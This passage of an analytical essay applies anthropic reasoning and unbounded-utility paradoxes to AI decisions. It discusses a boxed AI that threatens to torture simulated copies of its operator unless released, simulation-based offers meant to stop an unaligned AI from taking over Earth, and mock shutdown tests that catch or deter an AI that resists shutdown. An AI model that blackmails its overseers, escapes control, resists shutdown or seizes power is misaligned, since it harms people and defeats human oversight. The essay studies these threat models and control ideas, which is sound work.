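This assumes that the operator believes the AI. If the copies exist only with probability c, SSA and SIA give very different answers. Under SIA, the original has weight 1 and the copies have a total weight of cN, so the operator yields when L < cNT. Under SSA, with the original and any copies as the reference class, the operator yields when L < cNT/(N + 1 − cN). If c is 1 percent and the AI claims a million copies, an SIA operator yields whenever L is below 10,000 times T. An SSA operator yields only when L is below about 1 percent of T, because the probability of being a copy can never exceed c. Under SIA, the AI can overcome any fixed amount of doubt by claiming enough copies, unless c falls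 as the claimed number rises.

There are good reasons to keep c low. An AI that knows Dave only from a short conversation has little information for reconstructing his memories, and a copy that noticed a difference would no longer be in his position. The AI would also need enough computing power to run millions of human minds, and its developers would have to be reckless to provide it.

Even an operator who believes the threat can benefit from always refusing. An AI that knows enough about how Dave thinks to copy him accurately can also predict his answer. If he always refuses, making the threat uses computing time, gains the AI nothing and gives him a reason to switch it off. An AI that only wants to get out therefore has no motive to threaten him.

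The policy view accounts for this only if it includes the effect of the operator's policy on whether the AI makes the threat. Let T be 1, N a million and L 1,000. Once the copies exist, yielding leads to a total loss of 1,000 and refusing to a loss of a million. Suppose that the AI always threatens operators who would yield but threatens those who would refuse with probability r. The expected loss is 1,000 under a policy of yielding and 1,000,000r under a policy of refusing, so refusing is better if r is below one in a thousand. It may not be that low if the AI misjudges people or enjoys torture. The AI could also commit itself to carrying out the threat whatever the operator's policy is, in which case the advantage goes to whoever commits first and lets the other know.

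### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga (2002; journal version 2004) considers a similar threat with a single copy. The Philosophy Defense Force writes to Dr. Evil that it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of his battlestation, and that the duplicate is having exactly the same experiences, including reading the letter. If the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false messages.

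Elga defends a principle of indifference, under which Dr. Evil should consider it equally likely that he is the original and that he is the duplicate. Elga concludes, with some discomfort, that Dr. Evil ought to surrender. In the notation above, N and c are both 1, so Dr. Evil surrenders if L < T. SSA and SIA agree here, because the original and the duplicate certainly exist in the same world. Critics dispute whether the two should get equal weight.

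Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that indifference principles usually confuse risk, where the chances are known, with uncertainty, where they are not, and that they tend to produce incoherent views in paradoxical cases. Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, argues that Elga's derivation repeats a well-known mistake about the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors and a host who knows where the prize is opens another door with nothing behind it. People who see no benefit in switching doors overlook how the host chose which door to open. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, also re-examine the derivation, but they accept indifference as a reasonable principle and agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture enough.

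Rejecting equal weights may not help Dr. Evil much. If his probability of being the duplicate is d, he should surrender when dT > (1 − d)L, where T is how bad torture would be and L is how bad surrender would be. If torture is nine times as bad as surrender, he should surrender whenever d is above 10 percent. A reputation for never surrendering would protect him better, if the Force knew about it before making the duplicate.

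### From Nelson's promise to anthropic capture

In 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed using the same kind of threat to deter a rogue AI, in a post to the SL4 mailing list. He later listed the proposal's weaknesses on his blog, most recently in *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012). In his example, a rogue AI wants to complete a long calculation and is about to convert the Earth into computing hardware, which would kill everyone. People promise beforehand that if they ever get a friendly AI, they will use it to simulate the rogue AI up to that moment. If the simulated AI goes ahead, they will shut it down before it finishes the calculation. If it relents, they will let it finish. A real rogue AI that has read the promise can't tell whether it is the simulated one.

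Even a slight suspicion that it is in a simulation may be enough to deter such an AI. Let s be the probability it assigns to this, and suppose it has a 99.9 percent chance of finishing its computation with the Earth's resources and a 99 percent chance without them. Relenting is better if 0.99 > 0.999(1 − s), or when s exceeds about 0.9 percent. The deterrent is this strong because the AI's goal is finite and an answer computed inside a simulation satisfies it as well as any other.

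Nelson also proposed an "Open Promise", under which people would ask a future AI which promise would have worked best and then keep that one. He limited it to roughly a hundred-thousandth of humanity's resources and excluded anything blatantly unethical. When he came across Elga's paper, he recognised the similarity but guessed that Elga himself wouldn't give in in Dr. Evil's place. If Nelson is right, an AI might not give in either.

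Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* briefly discusses the idea under the name "anthropic capture". *Message to Any Future AI* extends Nelson's proposal and argues that an AI is probably in a simulation that tests its benevolence towards humans. On this view, the number of nested simulations is unknown, so an AI that discovered it was in one simulation would still have to wonder whether the world outside was another.

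### Ten planets for one

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) gives the most detailed version of the offer. Matolcsi imagines that humanity succeeds in aligning a superintelligence and settles a large part of the universe. Humanity then simulates many societies that are about to build advanced AI. When an unaligned AI takes over one of these societies, the simulators watch what it does. To earn a reward of ten real planets, the AI must prevent other dangerous AIs, leave the humans unharmed, and change its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do all this before it becomes intelligent enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it doesn't, it can expect at most a server to run on.

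An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible loses one planet by sparing the Earth in reality and gains ten by sparing it in a simulation. Sparing it is therefore worth

10s − (1 − s) = 11s − 1

planets, which is positive when s exceeds 1/11, or about 9.1 percent. (The threshold in the shutdown example was also 1/11 because its payoffs had the same ten-to-one ratio.) Matolcsi asks for so little because the simulators have to offer more than they request. Persuading the AI to accept shutdown would be far more expensive. If the AI could gain the equivalent of 1,000 planets by staying on, a reward of ten would be enough only if s exceeded 1,000/1,010, or 99 percent.

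An AI with a limited goal, such as its own survival, is easier to persuade. Matolcsi would ask it to hand over power to a successor that is aligned with humanity and also protects the old AI. In the simulations, an AI that hands over power is sure to survive, one that keeps power but spares the humans has a 50 percent chance, and one that harms them needlessly has at most 25 percent. Suppose that in reality the AI would certainly survive if it kept power but would have only a 90 percent chance if it gave power up. If s is the probability it assigns to being in a simulation, handing over power is better for it than keeping power and sparing the humans when 0.5s > 0.1(1 − s), or when s exceeds 1/6.

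An AI could treat all this as blackmail and refuse, as Dave can. Nelson lists an AI that ignores or retaliates against coercion among the ways deterrence could fail. Matolcsi answers that most AIs would welcome his offer. In Armstrong's threat, a policy of refusing prevents the copies' suffering, whereas refusing Matolcsi's offer mainly deprives the AI of planets. Oliver Habryka nevertheless expects that mature superintelligences would retaliate against people who fooled young ones. In the discussion of Matolcsi's post, he prefers acausal trade, in which agents in separate worlds predict what the others will do and cooperate without communicating.

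### Many simulations or one large payment

The value of s depends on the rule for weighting observers. Suppose humanity has a 1 percent chance of aligning its AI. If humanity succeeds, it either runs 100 simulations and offers ten planets in each, or runs one simulation and offers 1,000 planets. If it fails, there is one real unaligned AI. The table shows the value, in planets, of sparing the Earth. The SSA column includes only these unaligned AIs in the reference class. Both the SSA and SIA columns assume that each AI counts only its own reward or loss.

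| Offer | Probability of simulation under SSA | Value under SSA | Probability of simulation under SIA | Value under SIA | Value on the policy view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 simulations, 10 planets each | 1% | −0.89 | 50.3% | +4.53 | +9.01 |
| 1 simulation, 1,000 planets | 1% | +9.01 | 1% | +9.01 | +9.01 |

Nate Soares, whose essay *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* criticised earlier versions of the idea, argued in the same discussion that the number of simulations doesn't matter. The policy view supports his argument, since it gives both offers the same value. Matolcsi agrees for an AI that maximises expected utility in this way. He would still run many simulations, because the first AI to take over may reason more naively and respond to a high probability of being in a simulation.

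That precaution helps with an SIA reasoner that gains little from planets beyond the first few, since it would care more about s than about the size of the reward. It makes things worse with an SSA reasoner that counts only its own reward. This AI puts s at 1 percent however many simulations there are, so splitting the payment only makes the reward smaller.

### Who would pay

If success is rare, the survivors must offer a lot. If a fraction p of worlds succeed, the survivors in each must offer more than (1 − p)/p planets for every planet they want an AI to spare in a failed world. If p is 1 percent, that is 99 planets. Soares suspects that p is far smaller. In his example, humanity survives only if 75 even-odds quantum events all turn out favorably, so p is 2⁻⁷⁵ and the survivors must offer about 3.8 × 10²² planets for each one spared. He estimated that they would struggle to get even one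 star in exchange for all their matter.

Matolcsi replied that the count needn't start from the present situation. It could start 200 years ago, or include any civilisation similar enough to make the same promise. Soares objected that the people who would care most about us, those whose worlds split from ours at the last minute, are nearly all dead too. Evolved species in general include many more survivors, he said, but they also have many more failed worlds to rescue. Matolcsi answered that only the ratio of successful to failed worlds matters. Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the same discussion, guessed that evolved life controls about half of all resources and thought that even a thousandth might be enough. With p at 1 in 1,000, a civilisation would have to give up 999 planets, which it could easily do if it had many galaxies.

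An AI that spares the Earth could also lose more than one planet if doing so delays its expansion into space. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts three galaxies permanently out of reach, about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. Allowing for aliens who might claim territory first, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one part in 100 million. Ten planets wouldn't make up for that, so he would give an AI that cares about the delay a reward larger than its expected loss.

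The survivors may be able to give up planets but choose not to. Soares thinks they would have better uses for the planets, because one big universe would be more than twice as good as two small ones. Matolcsi answers that many people would gladly give up a few planets to save their friends' counterparts, and could do so from their own share even if committed utilitarians refused. Wei Dai doubts that anyone today can make a promise that binds their future self, and compares such a promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books. Matolcsi thinks a rich adult would keep that vow if it took only a hundred-millionth of his money. Dai replies that people gain less and less from extra money, whereas future utilitarians may value every additional planet as much as the last, so giving up even a small fraction would be a real sacrifice to them.

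The AI can't check whether people will keep their promise. If it thinks there is a 1 percent chance that they will, the offer's expected value is a hundredth of what they promised. They could offer a hundred times as much, but a larger promise is harder to believe.

### Whether the AI could tell

Soares argued that people can't fool a superintelligence with simulations built on today's technology. Matolcsi accepts this but relies on simulators with the resources of many galaxies and help from superintelligent AI. If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, these simulators could use real planets and monitor them with tiny robots. They could also interfere with the simulated AI's senses and thinking. As a real AI expanded, it would become more confident that nobody would simulate a world that large, which is another reason Matolcsi wants it to commit early.

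Matolcsi insists that every being the simulators create must eventually be glad to exist. An AI whose life is constant misery could therefore infer that it is real rather than simulated, and the offer would no longer influence it. Matolcsi accepts this gap in his proposal because he considers the ethical rule more important.

An AI may also ignore the possibility that it is simulated for reasons unrelated to evidence. Nelson suggests that its creators might program it to assume that its world is real, or that the assumption might have proved useful as the AI evolved. He also mentions AIXItl, a theoretical intelligent agent that can't act constructively in a world with computers as powerful as itself. Such a system would have difficulty modelling most of the civilisations that could be simulating it.

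### Rival simulators

Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that an AI that wins can run simulations too. If p is 1 percent and successful humans run a million simulations, an unaligned AI that wins would need to run only about 192,000 to lower the probability that a younger AI in its position is in a human simulation to 5 percent, which is below 1/11.

But extra simulations that offer no reward lower the young AI's chance of being in reality by the same factor as its chance of being in a human simulation, so the balance between ten planets in a human simulation and one planet in reality stays the same. To change the decision, the winning AI would have to reward simulated AIs that take the Earth. In this example, it would need to give them about 101,000 planets in total to outweigh the human offer, in order to keep one planet. Matolcsi makes the same basic point, that running the simulations takes far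 fewer resources than outbidding humanity.

The reply is less convincing for an AI that wants only to survive, since a winning AI could guarantee survival to all its simulated copies using few resources. Matolcsi says he doesn't know how to reason about this strategy. Other civilisations might also run simulations with different aims. If there were many equally plausible simulators, the AI might not know what would please them and do what it wanted. He thinks a successful humanity would remain one of the most obvious candidates for the simulator.

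### Whose worlds count

Soares distinguishes a 20 percent chance of success from success in 20 percent of worlds. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and nearly all worlds succeed if it is easy and nearly all fail if it is hard. Before anyone knows which is true, the chance of success, p, is about 50 percent, and successful worlds would have to offer an AI about one planet to spare the Earth. An AI that has taken over may be able to work out that alignment was hard. It would then expect almost no successful worlds to exist, and the offer needed may be closer to 10²² planets. On the policy view, the AI should choose as it would have chosen before finding out. An AI that uses its latest probabilities would take the Earth.

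Matolcsi suggests the simulators could tamper with an AI's thinking so that it wrongly concludes humanity had almost no chance. A real AI that reached this conclusion couldn't be sure that tampering hadn't caused it. The simulators could also simulate unusually incompetent civilisations, which would suggest to the AI that more capable ones exist elsewhere.

If the multiverse contains infinitely many real AIs and infinitely many simulated ones, counting them can't determine s, just as it couldn't determine p for infinitely many operators. Listing them alternately suggests a probability of 1/2. Listing the same AIs with one simulated AI after every twenty real ones suggests 1/21, which is below the threshold of 1/11.

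A measure avoids this problem, but the result depends on how it treats copies. Suppose successful worlds have 1 percent of the total weight of quantum branches and each contains a million simulations. If every copy gets the full weight of its branch, s is about 99.99 percent and the AI should spare the Earth. If the copies share that weight, s is 1 percent and an AI that counts only its own reward should take the Earth. Description-length weighting also gives about 1 percent if picking out one copy takes twenty extra bits, because that divides each copy's weight by about a million. Soares seems closer to the lower figure, since he thinks he is in a simulation only to a small degree compared with ordinary physics. The policy view doesn't need a rule for dividing weight among copies, but it still needs a weight for each branch.

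### Tests that an AI cannot remember

A developer can create the same kind of doubt without a future civilisation. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models a principal who wants to give a task to an AI whose goals may conflict with the principal's. The principal can't restrict the AI's options or punish it, but can simulate the task and impose imperfect recall, so that the AI doesn't know whether it is being tested. By committing to a testing mechanism, the principal can both screen out a misaligned AI and discipline its behaviour.

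A simplified example about shutdown shows how the two effects work. A developer runs n mock shutdowns and deploys the AI only if it complies with all of them. After deployment comes one real shutdown. A misaligned AI gets 10 if it resists the real shutdown, 1 if it complies after a period of useful work, and 0 if the developer never deploys it. Because every session looks the same and the AI remembers none of the others, it resists with the same probability q each time. Its expected payoff is

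(1 − q)ⁿ(1 + 9q).

With no tests, the best value of q is 1, so the AI always resists. With one test, it is 4/9. The test catches the AI 44 percent of the time, and about 25 percent of the time the AI passes and then resists the real shutdown. With nine or more tests, the best value is 0 and the AI always complies.

If the AI gets nothing from complying, the tests work mainly by catching it. The AI's expected payoff is 10q(1 − q)ⁿ, which is highest when q is 1/(n + 1). With nine tests, the AI resists 10 percent of the time in each session. The developer catches it before deployment in about 61 percent of cases, and it resists the real shutdown in about 4 percent. With 99 tests, it resists the real shutdown in about 0.4 percent of cases.

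The developer chooses the number of tests and carries out the consequences, so this method, unlike Matolcsi's offer, doesn't depend on guesses about distant worlds. But it works only if the AI can't tell the sessions apart. If the AI could remember nine mock shutdowns and knew that the tenth was real, it would comply nine times and then resist. A clue that appeared only after deployment, such as messages from real customers, would have the same effect.

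## A number of copies with no upper limit

The deciders so far had some idea of how many copies there could be, whether ten operators or a million simulations. If nobody can put a limit on the number, the calculations can fail even though the true number is certainly finite.

Suppose a developer tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss k, the developer deploys 2ᵏ copies of an AI system, each with its own operator. This outcome, world k, has probability 2⁻ᵏ and contains 2ᵏ operators. The operators know the procedure but not k. The system is safe if k is odd and harmful if k is even. This case is invented, like the other shutdown examples below. Each world adds 2⁻ᵏ × 2ᵏ = 1 to the expected number of operators, so the expected number is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite, even though every world contains finitely many operators.

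### An infinite expected number

Under SIA, each world's weight is the 1 it adds to the expected number. The total of these weights is infinite, so dividing by it, as in the formula from Gunter, gives each world a probability of zero. An operator who uses SIA would be certain that k isn't 1, that it isn't 2, and so on through every possible value.

She also can't say how likely the system is to be safe, because the proportion of safe worlds depends on the order in which she counts them, as it did with infinitely many real and simulated AIs. A commenter on *Breaking The Fourth Wall*, a blog post that defends SIA, points out that some proportions never converge even in the usual order. For example, the share of whole numbers that begin with the digit 1 keeps rising and falling between about 11 and 56 percent as the count goes higher.

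This happens even if the operator thinks the coin tosses are very unlikely. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the developer used them, and is sure that she is the only operator if it didn't. Under SIA, she multiplies that small chance by the expected number of operators, which is infinite, and becomes certain that the developer tossed coins. If she then learns that there are at most 1,000 operators, only the first nine of the coin-toss worlds remain, and the probability that the developer tossed coins falls from 1 to about nine in a million. Her belief depends almost entirely on whether she can rule out very large numbers of operators.

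SSA has no such problem in this case. With only the operators in the reference class, world k keeps its probability of 2⁻ᵏ, and the system is safe with probability 2/3. Armstrong makes the same distinction. Both assumptions fail if there are infinitely many observers, but SIA also fails if only the expected number is infinite.

He also writes that anthropic decision theory works as usual, even with infinitely many observers, if utilities are bounded or the number of options is finite. As an example of bounded utilities, suppose that in every world the operators share a single AI with the usual payoffs. A policy of running it is worth 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 100, or about −26.7, so they should shut it down. The number of operators doesn't affect this calculation, which uses only the probabilities of the worlds, and those add up to one.

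The second condition, a finite number of options, is enough if "options" means possible outcomes, because finitely many finite utilities always have a largest and a smallest. It isn't enough if "options" means the actions open to each operator. The operators in the next example have only two actions, and one of them has no definite value.

### When the order of the worlds decides

Suppose each operator again has her own AI, and running it is worth +1/k to operator k if k is odd and −1/k if k is even. No operator can gain or lose more than 1, but total gains and total losses each grow without limit as the number of operators increases.

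| World | Probability | Operators | Payoff to each | Total payoff | Total × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | −1/2 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | +1/3 | +2.67 | +1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 | −1/4 | −4 | −1/4 |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 1,048,576 | −1/20 | about −52,429 | −1/20 |

On the policy view, the value of running is the sum of the last column over all worlds. Taken in order, it is

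1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … = ln 2, or about 0.69,

so the operators should run their systems. But suppose they take one safe world, then nine harmful ones, then the next safe world, then the next nine harmful ones. The sum begins 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 − … − 1/18, which is already about −0.41, and it settles close to that figure. The operators should now shut their systems down, although they have counted exactly the same worlds with the same probabilities and payoffs.

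In general, taking *a* safe worlds for every *b* harmful ones gives a total of ln 2 + ½ ln(*a*/*b*). With one safe world for every four harmful ones, the total is zero. Other arrangements can give any number, as Bernhard Riemann proved in the nineteenth century for every series of this kind, because the gains and the losses each add up to infinity. A sum is independent of order only if its terms still have a finite total when all the minus signs are removed. Standard probability theory therefore assigns no expected value to a gamble like this one.

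If the operators add up the outcomes in order of the number of copies and stop at a single limit, running the system has a positive value however high the limit is, because the sum never falls below 1/2. But safe and harmful systems may have different limits. Suppose safe systems need so much hardware that there can be at most 32 copies, harmful ones can reach 16.8 million, and larger deployments fail and have zero value. Running is then worth 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 minus the losses from the first twelve harmful worlds, or about −0.02. The operators therefore have to know roughly where the limit is for each kind of system, even if both limits are high, and not just that some limit exists.

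An operator who counts only her own payoff and uses SSA avoids these problems. The value she assigns to running the system is the sum of the terms ±1/k, each multiplied by 2⁻ᵏ, which is about +0.41 regardless of the order in which the terms are added. The same is true of operators who care about the average payoff in each world, although averaging treats a million disasters as no worse than one.

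### Pascal's mugging

An enormous number can cause trouble even when every expected value is finite. Suppose the probability of harm is 10 percent, so running the AI is worth −1 with the usual payoffs. A stranger tells the operator that N people elsewhere will each lose one unit unless she lets the system run. If c is the probability that the stranger is telling the truth, running is worth cN − 1, and she should let it run whenever c is greater than 1/N. If N is a trillion, a probability slightly above one in a trillion is enough.

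Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced this problem in 2007 as Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly loss. The boxed AI's threat to Dave is similar, since the AI can always claim more copies. The operator could become more sceptical as N rises, but c would have to fall at least as fast as 1/N, and ordinary ways of assigning probabilities don't make it fall that fast. The claim "ten to the power of a hundred people" is hardly more complicated than "a trillion people". If simpler claims are more probable, the two should get fairly similar probabilities, although the first number is 10⁸⁸ times as large.

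Armstrong accepts this kind of reasoning. He says that the altruistic philosopher who bets at a trillion trillion to one is behaving no more strangely than anyone who maximises expected utility with huge utilities and tiny probabilities. The comparison is fair, but it makes the policy view depend on whether maximising expected utility works in such cases.

### The St. Petersburg game

If every copy in the coin-toss example is safe and worth +1 to its operator, running the AI has a 1/2 chance of producing a total of 2, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. This is the St. Petersburg game, which mathematicians have discussed since the eighteenth century, with copies of an AI in place of money. Each possible total adds 1 to the expected value, so it is infinite.

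An operator who accepts this can no longer weigh the possibility against anything else. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the developer used the coin tosses and every system is safe, and that otherwise running the AI would cause a disaster with a loss of a billion units. The expected value of running it is still infinite, and would be the same if the two probabilities were reversed. Replacing the safe copies with the alternating gains and losses from the previous example would make the expected value undefined, however small the probability.

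Russell and Isaacs (2020) argue in *Infinite Prospects* that the St. Petersburg game can't simply be worth an infinite amount. They describe Lin, who values money in proportion to its amount and prefers one gamble to another if it is sure to turn out at least as well and may turn out better. A version of the game that stops after n tosses is worth n dollars to her. The full game is better than that for every n, so it is worth more than any finite sum. But it always pays a finite sum, so anything better than every finite sum, such as true love, is worth more than the game. No single outcome can be worth exactly as much as the game, so Lin has no fair price for it.

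### What has to give way

The trouble doesn't come only from the formula for expected value. A proof in Paul Christiano's post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* uses three assumptions about preferences between gambles:

- Antisymmetry: two gambles can't each be better than the other.
- Unbounded utility: there is an endless series of prizes, each so good that an even chance of it or nothing is better than having the previous prize for sure.
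- Dominance: replacing parts of a gamble with something better makes the whole gamble better, even if it has infinitely many parts.

Suppose a gamble gives a 1/2 chance of the first prize, a 1/4 chance of the second, a 1/8 chance of the third, and so on. A new gamble replaces every prize with an even chance of the next prize or nothing. Each replacement is an improvement, so by dominance the new gamble is better than the old one. But the new gamble also has a 1/4 chance of the second prize, a 1/8 chance of the third, and so on. It differs from the old one only in having a 1/2 chance of nothing instead of a 1/2 chance of the first prize. So the old gamble is also better than the new one, which violates antisymmetry.

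Christiano gives up unbounded utility. He says he might care twice as much about one universe as about one ten billion times smaller, or hardly more at all, but not ten billion times as much. Nate Soares objected in the discussion that the proof also needs a fourth assumption, that any infinite list of gambles, each with its own probability, can be combined into a single gamble. Someone who rejects this assumption can keep the other three. Christiano replied that contradictory preferences about a gamble are still worrying, even if nobody could ever offer it.

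*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) starts with a series of finite gambles. You have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Every exchange multiplies the prize by ten and makes it only 0.1 percent less likely. After 50,000 exchanges, your chance of getting anything is less than one in 10²¹.

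Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value gambles must have one of three unattractive features. On a timid theory, in some cases no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slightly lower probability of winning it. On a reckless theory, an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize is better than any given sure prize. On a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. If a theory isn't timid, some larger prize always makes up for a slight fall in probability, so a finite number of exchanges can take us from a sure prize to a gamble with as low a probability as we like. If the theory is also transitive, that last gamble is better than the sure prize, and the theory is reckless.

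Recklessness then produces a version of the St. Petersburg paradox. Under a reckless theory, for any prize there is a second so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than the first for sure, a third so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the second for sure, and so on. A gamble with a 1/2 chance of the second prize, a 1/4 chance of the third and so on is then better than each of its possible results. Beckstead and Thomas consider it very plausible that anything better than every possible result of a gamble is better than the gamble, but here that would make the gamble better than itself. A reckless theory must therefore violate either this principle or the principle that one gamble is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. They find violating the second even harder to accept. Unlike the usual discussions of St. Petersburg, this argument doesn't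 assume that anyone maximises expected utility.

Russell and Isaacs rely on the principle that if you would prefer B to A whichever of several possible facts you learned, you should prefer B to A now. Leonard Savage made a version for a finite number of possible facts, called the Sure Thing Principle, a foundation of standard decision theory. Russell and Isaacs extend it to a countably infinite number, and Lin violates the extended version. She has one St. Petersburg ticket, and someone across town offers her another one plus $100 in exchange. She pays $50 for the ride there. On the doorstep she learns that the other ticket has won $16, so she keeps her own, which is worth more to her than $116, and goes home. She would do the same whatever the other ticket had won, so by always choosing what she prefers, she is certain to end up $50 worse off than if she had stayed at home.

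An operator would be in Lin's position if she could run only one of two safe deployments, each with a number of copies set by coin tosses. Once she learned how many copies the first had, she would want to pay to switch to the second. She would also have reason to reject the advice of a better-informed friend who shared her values. Some philosophers reply that a person's choices at different times don't have to be consistent. Russell and Isaacs point out that this reply would also undermine the same argument for Savage's original principle, so it is no reason to accept his version and reject theirs.

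Their solution is less strict than bounded utility. They rule out any endless series of gambles in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, compared with some fixed alternative, but they allow one thing to be infinitely better than another. For example, Maggie may consider a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park. They therefore deny that rationality requires the Archimedean axiom, which says that the values of any two gambles are in some finite proportion. On this view, an operator could treat human extinction as infinitely worse than any ordinary accident, but she couldn't treat twice as many copies as twice as good no matter how many there already were.

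| Work | What can't all be true | What gives way |
|---|---|---|
| *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* | Antisymmetry, dominance and unbounded utility | Unbounded utility |
| Beckstead and Thomas | Transitivity, no timidity and no recklessness | They weigh the costs of timidity and recklessness without choosing |
| Russell and Isaacs | The extended Sure Thing Principle and endlessly doubling value | Endless doubling, and the Archimedean axiom as a requirement |

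### Putting a limit on value

Bounded utility gives the operators a definite answer. One method, from a comment on *Utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining*, is to add up everyone's welfare and apply a function that keeps rising but never passes a certain height, such as the arctangent. The comment recommends this only for finite populations, and every world here has a finite number of operators. If they apply the arctangent to each world's total payoff, multiply by the world's probability and add the results, running is worth about 0.37 whatever order they add the worlds in, so they should run their systems. The limit has to apply to the total, because each operator's own payoff never exceeds 1 even without a limit.

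The limit can also decide the result. Suppose the operators cap total gains at 2. Running the AI is then worth about +0.16 if they cap total losses at 100, but about −0.08 if they cap them at 10,000. It is hard to see what fact about the AI would make either cap on losses the right one. Beckstead and Thomas are especially doubtful about limits on how bad things can be, since an extra year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less just because many others have already happened. The same could be said of each additional group of people that a harmful AI injures.

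They also object that bounded value makes decisions depend on places nobody can affect. If a great deal of good already exists in distant galaxies, total value is near its ceiling, and helping people here adds almost nothing. This can reverse the operators' decision. If other galaxies contain 1,000 units of welfare and the operators include them in the total before applying the arctangent, running is worth about −0.00025, so they should shut their systems down. Gains can barely raise the total value any further, but a large enough loss could still cancel all the good elsewhere.

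Bounded value also makes people extremely cautious about good outcomes. Suppose ten billion years of happy life come very close to the limit. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a fair coin. The first pays ten billion years of happiness on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second pays 10⁸⁰ years of happiness on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. A bounded theory can rank the first bet higher because the extra second of misery outweighs the extra happiness. It can also give strange weight to unlikely possibilities. People in a utopia with a long and happy history might choose an act that helps a few of them only if a conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true over an act that helps all of them if it is false. They would do so because the world is far enough from the limit for help to matter much only if the conspiracy theory is true.

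### The leverage penalty

Robin Hanson suggested a response to Pascal's mugging that adjusts the probabilities rather than the values. If one person can decide the fate of N others, at most about one person in N can be in that position, so your prior probability of being that person should be no more than about 1/N. c then falls as fast as N rises, and claiming more victims no longer makes the threat stronger.

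The penalty works well for a single operator whose AI affects 2ᵏ people. It changes the probability of world k from 2⁻ᵏ to 3 × 4⁻ᵏ, and with gains and losses of 1/k for each person, running the AI is worth about 1.2 whatever order the worlds are added in. But in the original example, world k contains 2ᵏ people who each control one AI. No operator has unusual influence, so the penalty doesn't apply and the sum still depends on the order. Christiano makes this objection in the discussion of his post. He argues that if one person's decision could affect an enormous number of people, equally many people could be making ordinary decisions in similar ways, and the stakes would be just as high.

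The penalty also makes some reasonable beliefs almost impossible to reach. Suppose astronomers and engineers find good evidence that the future could contain 10⁵⁰ people and that one decision about an AI will determine whether it does. The operator starts by giving this claim a probability of about one in 10⁵⁰. Even if the evidence is a trillion times more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, her probability rises only to about one in 10³⁸. She would have to go on believing that the evidence was misleading, however carefully she checked it. Soares doesn't favour an artificial penalty either, but he wonders whether a better theory of how an observer fits into the world would make such situations improbable without one.

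A commenter on Christiano's post suggests more broadly that unbounded utility is acceptable as long as extremely good and bad events are sufficiently unlikely. If world k had probability 2 × 3⁻ᵏ, for example, the expected number of operators would be 4, SIA would work again, and a policy of running separate AIs would be worth about 1.02 in any order. But the operators don't choose these probabilities. If the coin is fair and the developer really will keep doubling the copies, world k has probability 2⁻ᵏ. The operators can reasonably doubt that any developer has enough computers to continue forever, but then they have to ask again where the limits are.

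### Ignoring small probabilities

Another response is to treat sufficiently unlikely outcomes as impossible. Beckstead and Thomas consider the simplest version hopeless because it depends on how finely you describe the outcomes. If you have a 1/2 chance of ten happy years, you can count those years as one likely outcome or divide them into countless slightly different ten-year lives, each very unlikely. They therefore formulate a better version, tail discounting, which ignores the very best and very worst results of a gamble except to break ties. With a threshold of one in a million, the operators count only the first twenty or so worlds, and running is worth about 0.7.

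The improved version still treats probabilities just above and just below the threshold completely differently. Near the threshold, it can rank saving one life above saving 10⁸⁰ lives because saving the one is very slightly more likely. Tail discounting can also still favor long shots. If the threshold is 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize can outweigh any sure prize.

Ignoring small risks creates a further problem when many people follow the same rule. If each of a million operators ignores an independent one-in-a-million risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 percent. On the policy view, the operators would apply the threshold to the combined results of their policy, and a 63 percent risk would be far too large to ignore. But to do this, they need to know roughly how many operators there are.

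### Options that can't be compared

The operators might instead accept that running and shutting down cannot be ranked. The comment that suggests the arctangent also mentions stochastic dominance, under which one gamble is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Running has a 2/3 chance of a total of at least 1, which shutdown cannot produce. But running also has a 1/3 chance of causing a loss, and shutdown has none. Neither option dominates, so by this standard the operators may do either.

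Russell and Isaacs assume that any two options can be ranked, although they mention that Christopher Meacham uses a related result to argue against this. Without this assumption, an operator who gives the coin tosses some small probability can still compare two ways of shutting the system down if one is cheaper in every world. But she loses guidance about whether to run the system, which is the choice she has to make.

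The operator can also end up worse off through a series of permissible choices. Suppose running the system comes with a bonus of 5 units in every world. This is clearly better than running it without the bonus, but neither is comparable with shutdown. She could therefore permissibly exchange running with the bonus for shutdown, then exchange shutdown for running without the bonus, and end up 5 units worse off. She could avoid this by remembering her earlier choice and refusing the second exchange, but comparing the two options she has at that point gives her no reason to refuse.

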